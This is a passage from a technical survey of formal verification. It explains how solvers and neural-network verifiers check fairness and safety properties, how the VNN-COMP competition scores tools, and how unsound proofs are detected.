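A record of decisions can support precise conclusions if the query is about the decisions themselves. Suppose a lender's table contains these three applicants:

| Applicant | Gender | Credit score | Income | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Woman | 640 | 41,000 | Refused |
| Ben | Man | 640 | 41,000 | Approved |
| Carl | Man | 610 | 38,000 | Approved |

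An uninterpreted function is useful here because the lender's model really is unknown. Let f be any function of credit score and income, and assert that it reproduces every decision:

- f(640, 41,000) = refused
- f(640, 41,000) = approved
- f(610, 38,000) = approved

The first two lines contradict each other, so Z3 returns "unsat". This proves that no fixed rule based only on credit score and income could have made these decisions. Ana may have had debts that the table omits, so the result does not prove that the lender used gender. It would if the table listed every input to the model, Ana and Ben differed only in gender, and the lender used the same deterministic model for both.

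If Ben is not in the table, no two rows conflict and the answer is "sat". Large tables with many columns may contain few exact matches, so restricting f helps. Suppose the lender claims to approve applicants exactly when their credit score is at least s and their income at least m, but keeps both numbers secret. Z3 can treat s and m as unknowns. Carl's approval means s is at most 610 and m at most 38,000, so Ana should have been approved as well. The answer is again "unsat", which proves that the lender's claim is false whatever s and m are. Separate cut-offs for men and women would fit the table. An answer of "sat" would have shown only that some such rule fits the recorded decisions, not that the lender used it or will apply it to the next applicant.

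For group-level properties, arithmetic is enough. ProPublica used the same cut-off of 5 as Priya and Rao and counted the outcomes over two years:

| Defendants | Below 5, did not reoffend | 5 or more, did not reoffend | Below 5, reoffended | 5 or more, reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 990 | 805 | 532 | 1,369 |
| White | 1,139 | 349 | 461 | 505 |

One specification is that, among people who did not reoffend, the shares of black and white defendants who scored 5 or more on COMPAS differ by at most five percentage points. The records violate this, because the shares are 44.8% and 23.5%. Another is that, among people who scored 5 or more, the shares of black and white defendants who reoffended differ by at most five points. The records satisfy this, because the shares are 63.0% and 59.1%. Both results are exact for the same table, so whether COMPAS passes depends on the specification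 chosen.

They are also only as accurate as the table. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400 cases. At that rate, about 270 of the 7,214 defendants in its two-year analysis would have faulty records. Errors on that scale are unlikely to explain a 21-point gap between two groups, but a single error can create or hide a contradiction between two applicants like Ana and Ben. Anyone who finds such a pair should check both original files before accusing the lender.

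## Verifiers built for neural networks and how far they scale

Establishing how a model will treat the next applicant requires a proof about the trained function, because records only cover past decisions. General solvers such as Z3 run out of time on networks with a few hundred ReLUs, so researchers have built verifiers specifically for neural networks. The best can now prove properties of some networks with more than 100 million weights, but they still time out on others with fewer than 100,000.

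### Reluplex

The simplex method starts with values that may violate some bounds and repairs them one at a time. In 2017, Katz and colleagues extended it to repair ReLUs in the same way. Their solver, Reluplex, gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and temporarily lets the two take values that don't satisfy the ReLU function.

Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and we want to know whether any x between 0 and 1 gives y ≥ 0.5. Reluplex could proceed as follows:

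1. Every variable starts at 0, so y is too low. The solver raises it to 0.5.
2. Since y is the sum of the two ReLU outputs, the solver raises the output of the first ReLU to 0.5.
3. That ReLU now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which is wrong. The solver raises the input to 0.5.
4. The input equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The other ReLU now has an input of −0.5, and its output of 0 is already correct.

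All the constraints hold, so x = 0.5 is a solution. The solver found it without splitting the problem into cases where a ReLU is on or off.

Repairs alone might go on forever, so Reluplex splits a ReLU after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the bounds on other variables, which can show that further ReLUs must be on or off. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to determine the rest. For speed, their program uses rounded numbers instead of Z3's exact fractions. It regularly checks that the rounding errors stay small, but these checks do not guarantee soundness.

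### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, its developers trained 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed) and for a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks applies.

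The researchers wrote ten properties. These are the results for seven of them:

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and slow, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timeout for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In a similar situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
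| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Timeout for 1 network | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 network | 11 hours |

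Reluplex proved the other three properties for one network each, and one of these proofs took 50 hours.

The 35 failures of the second property turned out to be acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, so the specification was at fault. In the last row, however, the network contradicted the original table, and the developers planned to retrain it. All ten properties concern single pieces of advice. A later section covers whether aircraft that follow the advice stay apart over time.

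Reluplex also checked local robustness around five inputs, and the time this took depended heavily on the size of the region. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds when each of its values could change by up to 0.01, and four hours when each could change by up to 0.1.

General-purpose tools performed much worse than verifiers built for neural networks. Z3 solved none of eight simple queries. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three of them in about a second each but ran out of time whenever it had to split cases.

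ACAS Xu became a standard benchmark and is now easy. The current version has 186 queries, including all those on which Reluplex timed out. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three verifiers answered every query within the 116-second limit.

### From Reluplex to Marabou

Marabou is the successor to Reluplex, which was a proof of concept. According to *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), Marabou began as a new implementation of the Reluplex procedure but no longer uses it by default. It now adds up the mismatches between the inputs and outputs of all the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total to zero, rather than repairing one ReLU after another. If the total reaches zero, Marabou has found a solution. If the total gets stuck above zero, Marabou splits the ReLU that seems to affect it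 most.

Splitting has also become faster. Marabou now represents an inactive ReLU by changing a variable's bounds instead of adding an equation, which cuts the running time of its simplex engine by more than half. It can also produce proof certificates, which a later section covers.

Marabou accepts more than ten kinds of non-linear function and doesn't require a standard network format. Researchers used this flexibility to check Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on a shared computer cluster. The specification was that users cannot get their jobs scheduled earlier by misstating the resources they need. Marabou proved this for the vast majority of the workloads they examined, and found that users could cheat in some of the others.

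At every step of its search, Marabou also calculates upper and lower limits for the whole network, layer by layer. This is called bound propagation, and the fastest verifiers are now built around it.

### Bound propagation

The simplest version tracks an interval for each unit. The upper limit of a weighted sum z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b is its value when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. The lower limit is its value when these choices are reversed. If z lies between l and u, then ReLU(z) lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u).

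For the two-ReLU network from the section on Z3,

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so each weighted sum lies between −1 and 1. Each ReLU therefore returns at most 1, and the intervals give y ≤ 2. The true maximum is 1.

Linear bounds do better because they keep track of how both ReLUs depend on the same inputs. If l is below 0 and u above 0, the ReLU is undecided, and its graph lies on or below the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u):

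ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1, the right-hand side is (z + 1)/2. Adding the bounds for the two ReLUs gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + 0.5.

The terms with x₂ cancel, so y ≤ 1.5. This is better than 2, but it doesn't prove that y ≤ 1.2.

Both methods are examples of abstract interpretation, a theory from the late 1970s that also underlies the analysers for flight software. Urban and Miné explain that such methods are sound because they never leave out a behaviour that the program has, though they may include some that it does not. Rounding errors aside, a bound that is too high can therefore prevent a proof but cannot produce a false one.

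### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split an undecided ReLU into two cases and calculate new bounds for each. To prove that y ≤ 1.2, it could start with the first ReLU:

| Case | Bound on y | Largest value of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| First ReLU off | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 |
| First ReLU on | 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | 1.5 (too high, so split again) |
| Both on | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
| First on, second off | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |

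The proof ends with three cases instead of four because the second ReLU doesn't need to be split when the first is off. Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so verifying a large network depends on closing most branches early.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure. The program keeps a queue of cases. It takes a case from the queue and computes a bound on how far the outputs are from breaking the specification. If the bound is positive, the case is closed. Otherwise, the program splits the case on another ReLU and puts both halves in the queue. If the queue empties, the property holds. In practice, verifiers also search for counterexamples directly, since finding one ends the process.

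Ren and colleagues report that the resulting trees of cases for five small image classifiers range in size from 163 to 2,535. Most splits tighten the bound, and on four of the networks the bound never got worse along at least 97% of the paths through the tree. Their program uses this to split several ReLUs at once, going back if it has split more than necessary. This cuts the average verification time by 17% to 30%.

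A simple entry in the 2026 contest shows how much branching adds. It searches for counterexamples, then tries bound propagation once, without branching. It proved 54 ACAS Xu properties, while the best tools proved 139. On a set of malware classifiers, however, it settled 149 of 150 queries, so more elaborate methods were hardly needed there.

For networks with few inputs, splitting the range of an input can be better than splitting a ReLU. When Marabou divides a query among several processors, it splits input ranges by default if the network has at most ten inputs.

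### α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT

The verifier α,β-CROWN has won the contest every year since 2021. It combines branch and bound with linear bounds that it keeps adjusting in two ways, which the α and β in its name stand for.

The α in α,β-CROWN is the slope of a lower bound on an undecided ReLU. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU's graph, so the verifier can choose any slope in that range. For example, let y = x − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1. The true maximum of y is 0. With α = 0, the lower bound on the ReLU is 0, which gives only y ≤ x ≤ 1. With α = 1, the lower bound is x, which gives y ≤ 0. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes with the same kind of gradient method that trains networks.

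The verifier uses β to include the split constraints in its bound. Suppose it is working on the case x₁ ≤ x₂ and has the bound y ≤ x₁ − 0.5x₂. The largest value of this bound over all inputs between 0 and 1 is 1, at (1, 0), which is outside this case. Because x₂ − x₁ is never negative when x₁ ≤ x₂, adding β(x₂ − x₁) to the bound keeps it valid for any β ≥ 0. With β = 0.5, the bound becomes 0.5x₁, which is at most 0.5.

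All of this is mainly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very quickly and for many cases at once. The simplex method is much harder to run this way.

Recent versions also use a technique from *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) to remove inputs that need no further checking. In the two-ReLU network, for example, y ≤ x₁ + 0.5, so y can exceed 1.2 only if x₁ > 0.7. When x₁ is between 0.7 and 1, each weighted sum lies between −0.3 and 1, and the linear bounds give y ≤ 1.24. The same reasoning then leaves only x₁ > 0.98, where the bounds give y ≤ 1.02. This proves the property without splitting any ReLU. The developers report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that the technique more than halved the total running time on one class of control problems.

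NeuralSAT is closer to Z3. A SAT engine still makes guesses and a theory solver checks them, but each guess now sets a ReLU to on or off, and the theory solver uses bounds. If the SAT engine guesses that the first ReLU in our example is off, the bounds give y ≤ 1, which contradicts y > 1.2, so NeuralSAT can learn the clause "the first ReLU is on". This clause excludes two of the four combinations, whereas each clause in the earlier Z3 proof excluded only one. In a larger network, a learned clause can rule out branches in distant parts of the search. NeuralSAT's developers also stress that it needs no tuning for each benchmark.

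### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The next table gives results for α,β-CROWN from the 2026 contest. "Settled" means the verifier found a proof or a counterexample within the time limit.

| Networks | Weights and biases | Inputs that can vary | Queries | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | Up to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 100% |
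| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The number of ReLUs that the bounds leave undecided matters more, and it depends on the input region and the weights. In one of the contest's benchmarks, a program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to prove.

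The percentages also depend on the choice of queries. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers, the designers kept only hard queries by removing images that basic bound propagation could already verify, and they set a limit of 100 seconds. The impressive VGG16 result rests on 18 queries, some of which allow changes to only one pixel.

Verifiers often settle a query by finding a counterexample. For the traffic signs, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, and no tool proved anything. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, found a similar pattern among eight verifiers, mostly from the contests of 2021 and 2022. On CIFAR-10 networks with ReLUs, the verifiers that use graphics processors settled 2,364 of 2,500 queries, but only 102 of these were proofs. On the simpler MNIST digits, they settled 2,308 of 2,500, with 2,180 proofs. Both sets of queries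 allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.012, or about three of the 255 steps of brightness.

König also found that the same verifiers settled 93% of the queries about networks that use only ReLUs, but 38% when the networks also had max-pooling units, which pass on the largest of several values. Each max-pooling unit can have four or more cases, instead of a ReLU's two. Marabou, the only one of the other verifiers that could process networks with max-pooling, settled 5 of 500 queries.

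### Training networks to be verifiable

Ordinary training makes verification harder than necessary because it optimizes for correct answers on the training examples without tightening the bounds around them. Certified training calculates these bounds while the network is still learning and, if the bounds for an image don't rule out a wrong label, adjusts the weights to tighten them. The finished network tends to have fewer undecided ReLUs around each image, so a verifier needs fewer splits.

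The price is accuracy. Kaulen trained six networks for the 2026 contest with a method that combines such bounds with deliberately altered images. Ladner and colleagues give the results, with up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. These are four of the networks:

| Images and network | Permitted change per pixel | Correct on the original image | Proved correct for all permitted changes | Timed out |
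|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, wider network | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Ordinary classifiers, which are usually larger, label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Protection against changes of two brightness steps therefore lowers accuracy by perhaps ten percentage points. Protection against changes of eight steps, which are still hard for a person to see, lowers it by more than thirty.

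The timeouts also make it hard to compare networks. Of the two trained for changes of 2/255, the narrower one has more images proved safe, but the wider one could still be more robust, because some of the images that timed out may also be safe. The true share of safe images lies between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. Kaulen then picked 60 queries for the contest, ten from each of the six networks. In the earlier runs, 36 of these had taken more than 100 seconds or timed out. The best verifier in the contest settled 38 of the 60.

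### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, which are harder to bound than the networks above. A transformer uses attention to set how much each part of the input influences the others. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and passes the results through exponentials. Both steps remain nonlinear even after the verifier has split every ReLU.

The vision transformers in the contest are tiny, with two or three layers, and label about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers replaced one standard component with a simpler one to make verification easier. With changes of 1/255 per pixel and 100 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200. We can't confirm that result from the benchmark, because its designers removed the images for which they found counterexamples. A faulty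 tool that always returned "proved" would probably also get a perfect score.

A different approach is to work out how a transformer solves its task and base the proof on that. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) for small transformers that return the largest number in a short list. Running such a model on every possible list would prove its accuracy, but there are almost 17 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. The researchers had found that the model attends most to the largest number and then copies it to the output. A proof can therefore bound how strongly smaller numbers interfere, without going through every list. They tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the model, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds on its accuracy.

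In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. They proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. In both studies, the task had an exact mathematical definition, and people understood almost everything the network did. Gross and colleagues also found a serious obstacle to using the method on larger models. A trained network contains small irregularities that no explanation covers, and the allowances a proof must make for them add up.

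Frontier language models are far too large for any of these methods. They have hundreds of billions of weights, more than a million times as many as the vision transformers on which verifiers still time out. They also have many more layers, and bounds usually loosen with every layer.

The contest includes a language benchmark, but its proofs cover only a small network at the end of the system, because the language model that feeds it is currently too large to include. The language model turns a sentence into a list of numbers. The small network, which has 128 ReLUs, then uses 30 numbers to make a decision, such as whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and took the smallest box containing the resulting points. The specification requires the small network to give the same answer everywhere in the box. The two best verifiers settled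 all 1,080 queries, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Some of the counterexamples may be points that no sentence produces, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

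## Benchmark suites and competitions for provers and verifiers

Queries without known counterexamples cannot expose a verifier that always answers "proved". ACT's perfect result on the vision transformers remains unconfirmed for this reason. A benchmark suite therefore needs both true and false statements, with the answers known independently. If every statement is false, the scores don't show whether a program can prove anything.

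### Suites for first-order provers and SMT solvers

The standard problem library for first-order provers is TPTP, short for Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers. Geoff Sutcliffe and Christian Suttner started it in 1993, and it now holds more than 20,000 problems. A header in each file gives the problem's status. "Theorem" means the conclusion follows from the axioms, and "CounterSatisfiable" means some model of the axioms makes the conclusion false. Some problems are still open. The header also gives a difficulty rating from 0 to 1, based on the share of leading provers that fail on the problem.

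CASC, the annual contest based on TPTP, has separate divisions for proving theorems and for showing that a statement does not follow from the axioms. The organisers also test soundness by giving non-theorems to the provers and theorems to the model finders. Vampire has won the main first-order division almost every year since 2002, and E usually finishes near the top.

SMT-LIB is both the input language of SMT solvers and a library of several hundred thousand formulas, most of them labelled "sat" or "unsat". Its contest, SMT-COMP, ranks solvers separately for each combination of theories, such as linear arithmetic with uninterpreted functions. The first ranking criterion is the number of errors, so a solver with one wrong answer places below every solver with none, however many formulas it solves.

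The SAT engines inside SMT solvers have their own competition. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) reports that its solver Mallob won the 2026 track for 32 processor cores, solving 300 problems to the runner-up's 282. Mallob also won the 800-core track, but it was the only qualified entrant. A variant that checks its own proofs as it runs did much worse, although its answers are far more trustworthy.

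### How VNN-COMP states a question

VNN-COMP, the competition for neural network verifiers, has taken place every year since 2020. Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The network is in ONNX, a format that most machine-learning software can export, and the property is in VNN-LIB, a language whose first version was a small subset of SMT-LIB.

A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, not the property itself. For the earlier claim that the two-ReLU network never exceeds 1.2, the file asks for two inputs between 0 and 1 that give an output above 1.2. In VNN-LIB 2.0, after a line with the version number, it would read:

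```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X[0]) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X[1]) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.2))
```

As with Z3, "unsat" means that the property holds. For local robustness, the last assertion uses "or" to join one comparison for each wrong label, because an input is a counterexample if any wrong label scores at least as high as the right one.

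### What VNN-LIB 2.0 changed

The example above would have looked simpler in version 1.0, which had no declaration of the network. It relied on a convention that names starting with X are inputs and names starting with Y are outputs. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, list four faults of the old version and explain how the new one corrects them:

| Fault in version 1.0 | Consequence | Change in version 2.0 |
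|---|---|---|
| No formal grammar | Tools accepted incompatible variants of the language | A published grammar |
| One network with one input and one output | Users had to merge networks before verifying them | Several networks, several inputs and outputs, and access to hidden layers |
| No number types | A file could not say whether a proof should cover exact or rounded numbers | A declared type for every input and output |
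| No formal meaning | Nobody could prove that a tool reads a file correctly | A mathematical definition, written in the interactive theorem prover Agda |

The second fault matters for fairness because the query about two applicants needs two copies of the network. Under version 1.0, the user had to build a new ONNX file containing both copies, so the verified file was not the one the lender would run. The verifier also couldn't reuse the bounds it calculated for one copy on the other. In version 2.0, the user declares two networks and marks the second as equal to the first.

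Some VNN-COMP benchmarks had involved similar compromises. One benchmark concerns networks that predict how to run a power grid. Its designers built the equations for power flow into the networks because VNN-LIB 1.0 has no sine or cosine. Another concerns a database index that originally consisted of many small networks, with the first choosing which one to run next. Verifiers could not easily handle this choice, so the designers trained one larger network instead.

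One ambiguity remains because the meaning of a VNN-LIB file depends on the accompanying ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal definition. A working group has been writing one for part of ONNX since 2024 but has not announced a release date. Roy and colleagues address this by listing every definition that VNN-LIB requires from a network format, such as which numbers a type contains and which function a model computes. Once someone supplies these definitions for a particular version of ONNX, the meaning of every query is fixed.

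In 2026, every benchmark in the main part of the contest had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, though tools could still use the old format. Four additional benchmarks existed only in the new format, and between two and five tools solved at least one query on each. One of the four tests whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, a property that compares two inputs. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 of its queries.

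### Ten points for a right answer, minus 150 for a wrong one

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and 0 for a timeout, and it loses 150 for a wrong answer. The penalty discourages careless guessing, but a guess that is right with probability p still earns 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 93.75%.

The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and add up the results. A benchmark with 12 queries therefore counts as much as one with 1,080, so each query in the smaller one has 90 times the weight. A tool with negative points on a benchmark gets a score of 0 for it, so further mistakes there do not lower its total.

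Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew. The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 3,373 queries in its main part, and the organisers presented the results in Lisbon on July 24. The table combines the main scores from Kaulen and colleagues for 2025 and from Ladner and colleagues for 2026.

| Tool | 2025 score (maximum 1,600) | 2026 score (maximum 2,400) | Queries settled in 2026 | Penalties in 2026 |
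|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | – | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | – | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | – | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
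| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | – | 0 | 254 | 955 |

Vibecheck, a program written largely by AI, took second place. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak made it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It matched or beat α,β-CROWN on 15 of the 24 benchmarks and received no penalties. More than half of α,β-CROWN's lead over Vibecheck comes from the traffic-sign benchmark, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22.

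The penalties combine two very different failures: false proofs, which could lead someone to trust an unsafe network, and missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate received 955 penalties, and its developer traced the invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that processes them. On the benchmark of chatbot and medical sentences, Agate received 661 penalties, and other tools found valid counterexamples to 662 queries. Agate probably recognised that nearly all of these queries had counterexamples but wrote out the wrong numbers for them.

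NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on the same benchmark, which reduced its score there to 0. Without them it would have scored 89 and narrowly overtaken PyRAT for third place.

### Settling a disputed counterexample

When one tool reports a proof of a property and another reports a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample. If the output violates the property, the counterexample is valid and the proof is wrong. The burden of proof falls on the tool that reports the counterexample because its claim is easier to check, as running the network once takes a fraction of a second.

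Rounding complicates even this simple check. In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the two machines rounded differently. They published two sets of scores, one using an exact check and one using a tolerance of a millionth. Under the exact check, SobolBox had 1,122 correct "unsat" answers and 55 errors. With the tolerance, 382 of those correct answers became errors, because other tools' counterexamples to them were now accepted. NNV and nnenum also swapped places in the rankings.

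A tolerance can make two contradictory answers count as correct. The two-ReLU network never outputs more than 1, so a verifier can prove that its output is always below 1.00005. But the input (1, 0) gives exactly 1, which is only 0.00005 below that threshold. A check that allows errors of up to 0.0001 would therefore accept this input as a counterexample to a true statement.

For 2026, the organisers allowed no tolerance on the inputs and specified the software that runs the network. A counterexample whose output misses by at most 0.0001 still earns full points but no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof, so both tools in the example would score. This is fairer to the tools, but a user who wants to know whether the property holds would still have to check the exact numbers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on details of how the software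 calculates.

### When nobody knows the answer

Running a network can confirm a counterexample but not an "unsat" result, which claims that no counterexample exists. The contest accepts "unsat" as correct unless some tool produces a valid counterexample, so an unsound tool can score well on queries whose counterexamples are hard to find.

The 2026 contest credited SobolBox with 204 verified properties, including 115 for ACAS Xu, and penalised it only twice, although the tool does not prove its "unsat" answers. It runs the network on many inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and answers "unsat" if none of them breaks the specification. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, since a violation could lie between the points it tried. On a benchmark of image generators, SobolBox even earned points for an unproved answer, which may well be right, to a query that neither α,β-CROWN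 nor Vibecheck could settle.

Unconfirmed answers also affect other tools' scores. ACT's 200 answers set the maximum on the vision-transformer benchmark, so α,β-CROWN scored only 61.5 out of 100 for the 123 properties it proved there.

Agreement among several verifiers is limited evidence that a result is correct, because their errors are not independent. SuperSimple is built on the library that α,β-CROWN uses to calculate bounds, and Bright and Vibecheck use methods from the same line of research. An error in that shared library or mathematics could produce the same false proof in several tools. Many verifiers also analyze networks as if they computed with exact real numbers, although the networks run with rounded ones. If rounding breaks a property, these tools could all report that it holds even though the running program violates it.

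Disagreement is much more informative, because at least one of the tools must be wrong.

### Planted counterexamples

One remedy is to build queries whose answers are known in advance. SoundnessBench, from the team behind α,β-CROWN, contains networks with planted counterexamples that the usual search methods have difficulty finding. A verifier that reports "unsat" on such a query is wrong, even if no other tool can find the counterexample.

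In 2025, every query in SoundnessBench had a counterexample. The 2026 version has 60 queries of both kinds. Four tools proved all of the 14 properties that hold without a penalty on them, and a fifth, CORA, did the same but found no counterexamples. The other results differed widely:

| Tool | Valid counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 39 | 0 |
| n2v | 14 | 0 |
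| NeuralSAT | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 0 |

All eight of NeuralSAT's penalties were on queries for which α,β-CROWN found a valid counterexample. For two of them, no other tool found one. If NeuralSAT had reported a false proof on either of those two and α,β-CROWN had not entered, the contest would have accepted the proof. α,β-CROWN's only penalty was on the one query that no tool settled, apparently for a counterexample that failed the check.

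SAT ReLU, another benchmark with known answers, uses the link between ReLU networks and 3-SAT described in the section on Z3. Its designer generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas and turned each into a network. Four tools answered all 100 queries correctly. These networks have a single hidden layer and don't resemble trained ones, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how well a tool handles, for example, attention.

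*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents a benchmark suite for verifying the code that runs a network. The suite contains 912 pieces of C code, from single activation functions to whole networks, with answers known by construction or from testing every possible input. Because these are ordinary C programs, the suite also covers the rounding that many network verifiers ignore.

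### Fuzzing SMT solvers

Fuzzing tests a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. With an SMT solver, the difficulty is again knowing the right answer to each input. In *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion* (2020), Winterer, Zhang and Su solve this by combining formulas whose answers they already know.

The formulas x > 3 and y < 1 are both satisfiable. If z stands for x + y, then x in the first formula can be replaced with z − y. The combined formula, "z − y > 3 and y < 1", must also be satisfiable, because x = 4 and y = 0 satisfy the original formulas and give z = 4. A solver that answers "unsat" has a bug. In four months, testing with formulas combined this way found 45 confirmed bugs in two leading solvers, Z3 and CVC4. Of these, 29 were soundness bugs, meaning that the solver gave a wrong answer.

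The same researchers tried an even simpler method, which replaces one operator in a formula with another of the same type, such as < with ≤. This can change the answer, so they compared the two solvers' answers and also checked for crashes and invalid solutions. In a year, they found 819 confirmed bugs, including 184 soundness bugs. Both solvers had been widely used for years and had done well on standard benchmarks. The developers fixed most of the bugs, but fuzzing cannot show that none remain.

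### What a high score leaves out

Participants in VNN-COMP have a large say in which benchmarks it uses. A benchmark enters the main part of the competition if at least half of them vote for it, and developers of competing tools proposed at least 13 of the 24 benchmarks in 2026. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven. This doesn't seem to have decided first place, since α,β-CROWN scored about two points less than Vibecheck on those seven combined. However, a benchmark that uses a kind of network few tools can handle is unlikely to get enough votes.

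Participants can also tune their tools to each benchmark before the organisers release the final queries. The same verifier may therefore give worse results on a new network that its developers have not tuned it for.

Most of the properties are local. At least 2,200 of the 3,373 queries concern a small region around one image or sentence, so settling them would establish nothing about inputs outside those regions. Some benchmarks cover every input in a large range. In Cersyve, for example, tools must determine whether a safety condition holds in every state of a simple control system, but the benchmark has only 12 queries, and its networks have at most six inputs.

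A lender choosing a verifier would find a trial on its own network more useful than the ranking. The organisers published their evaluation platform in 2026, so anyone with a suitable server can now run the tools under the same procedure.

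## When a verifier is wrong and how its proofs are checked

Planted counterexamples can expose an unsound verifier, but they cannot show that a particular "unsat" is correct. An "unsat" can be misleading in two ways. A bug may make the verifier report "unsat" when the property fails even for the network as a mathematical function. Or the verifier may be right about that function, but rounding in the program that computes it may break the property.

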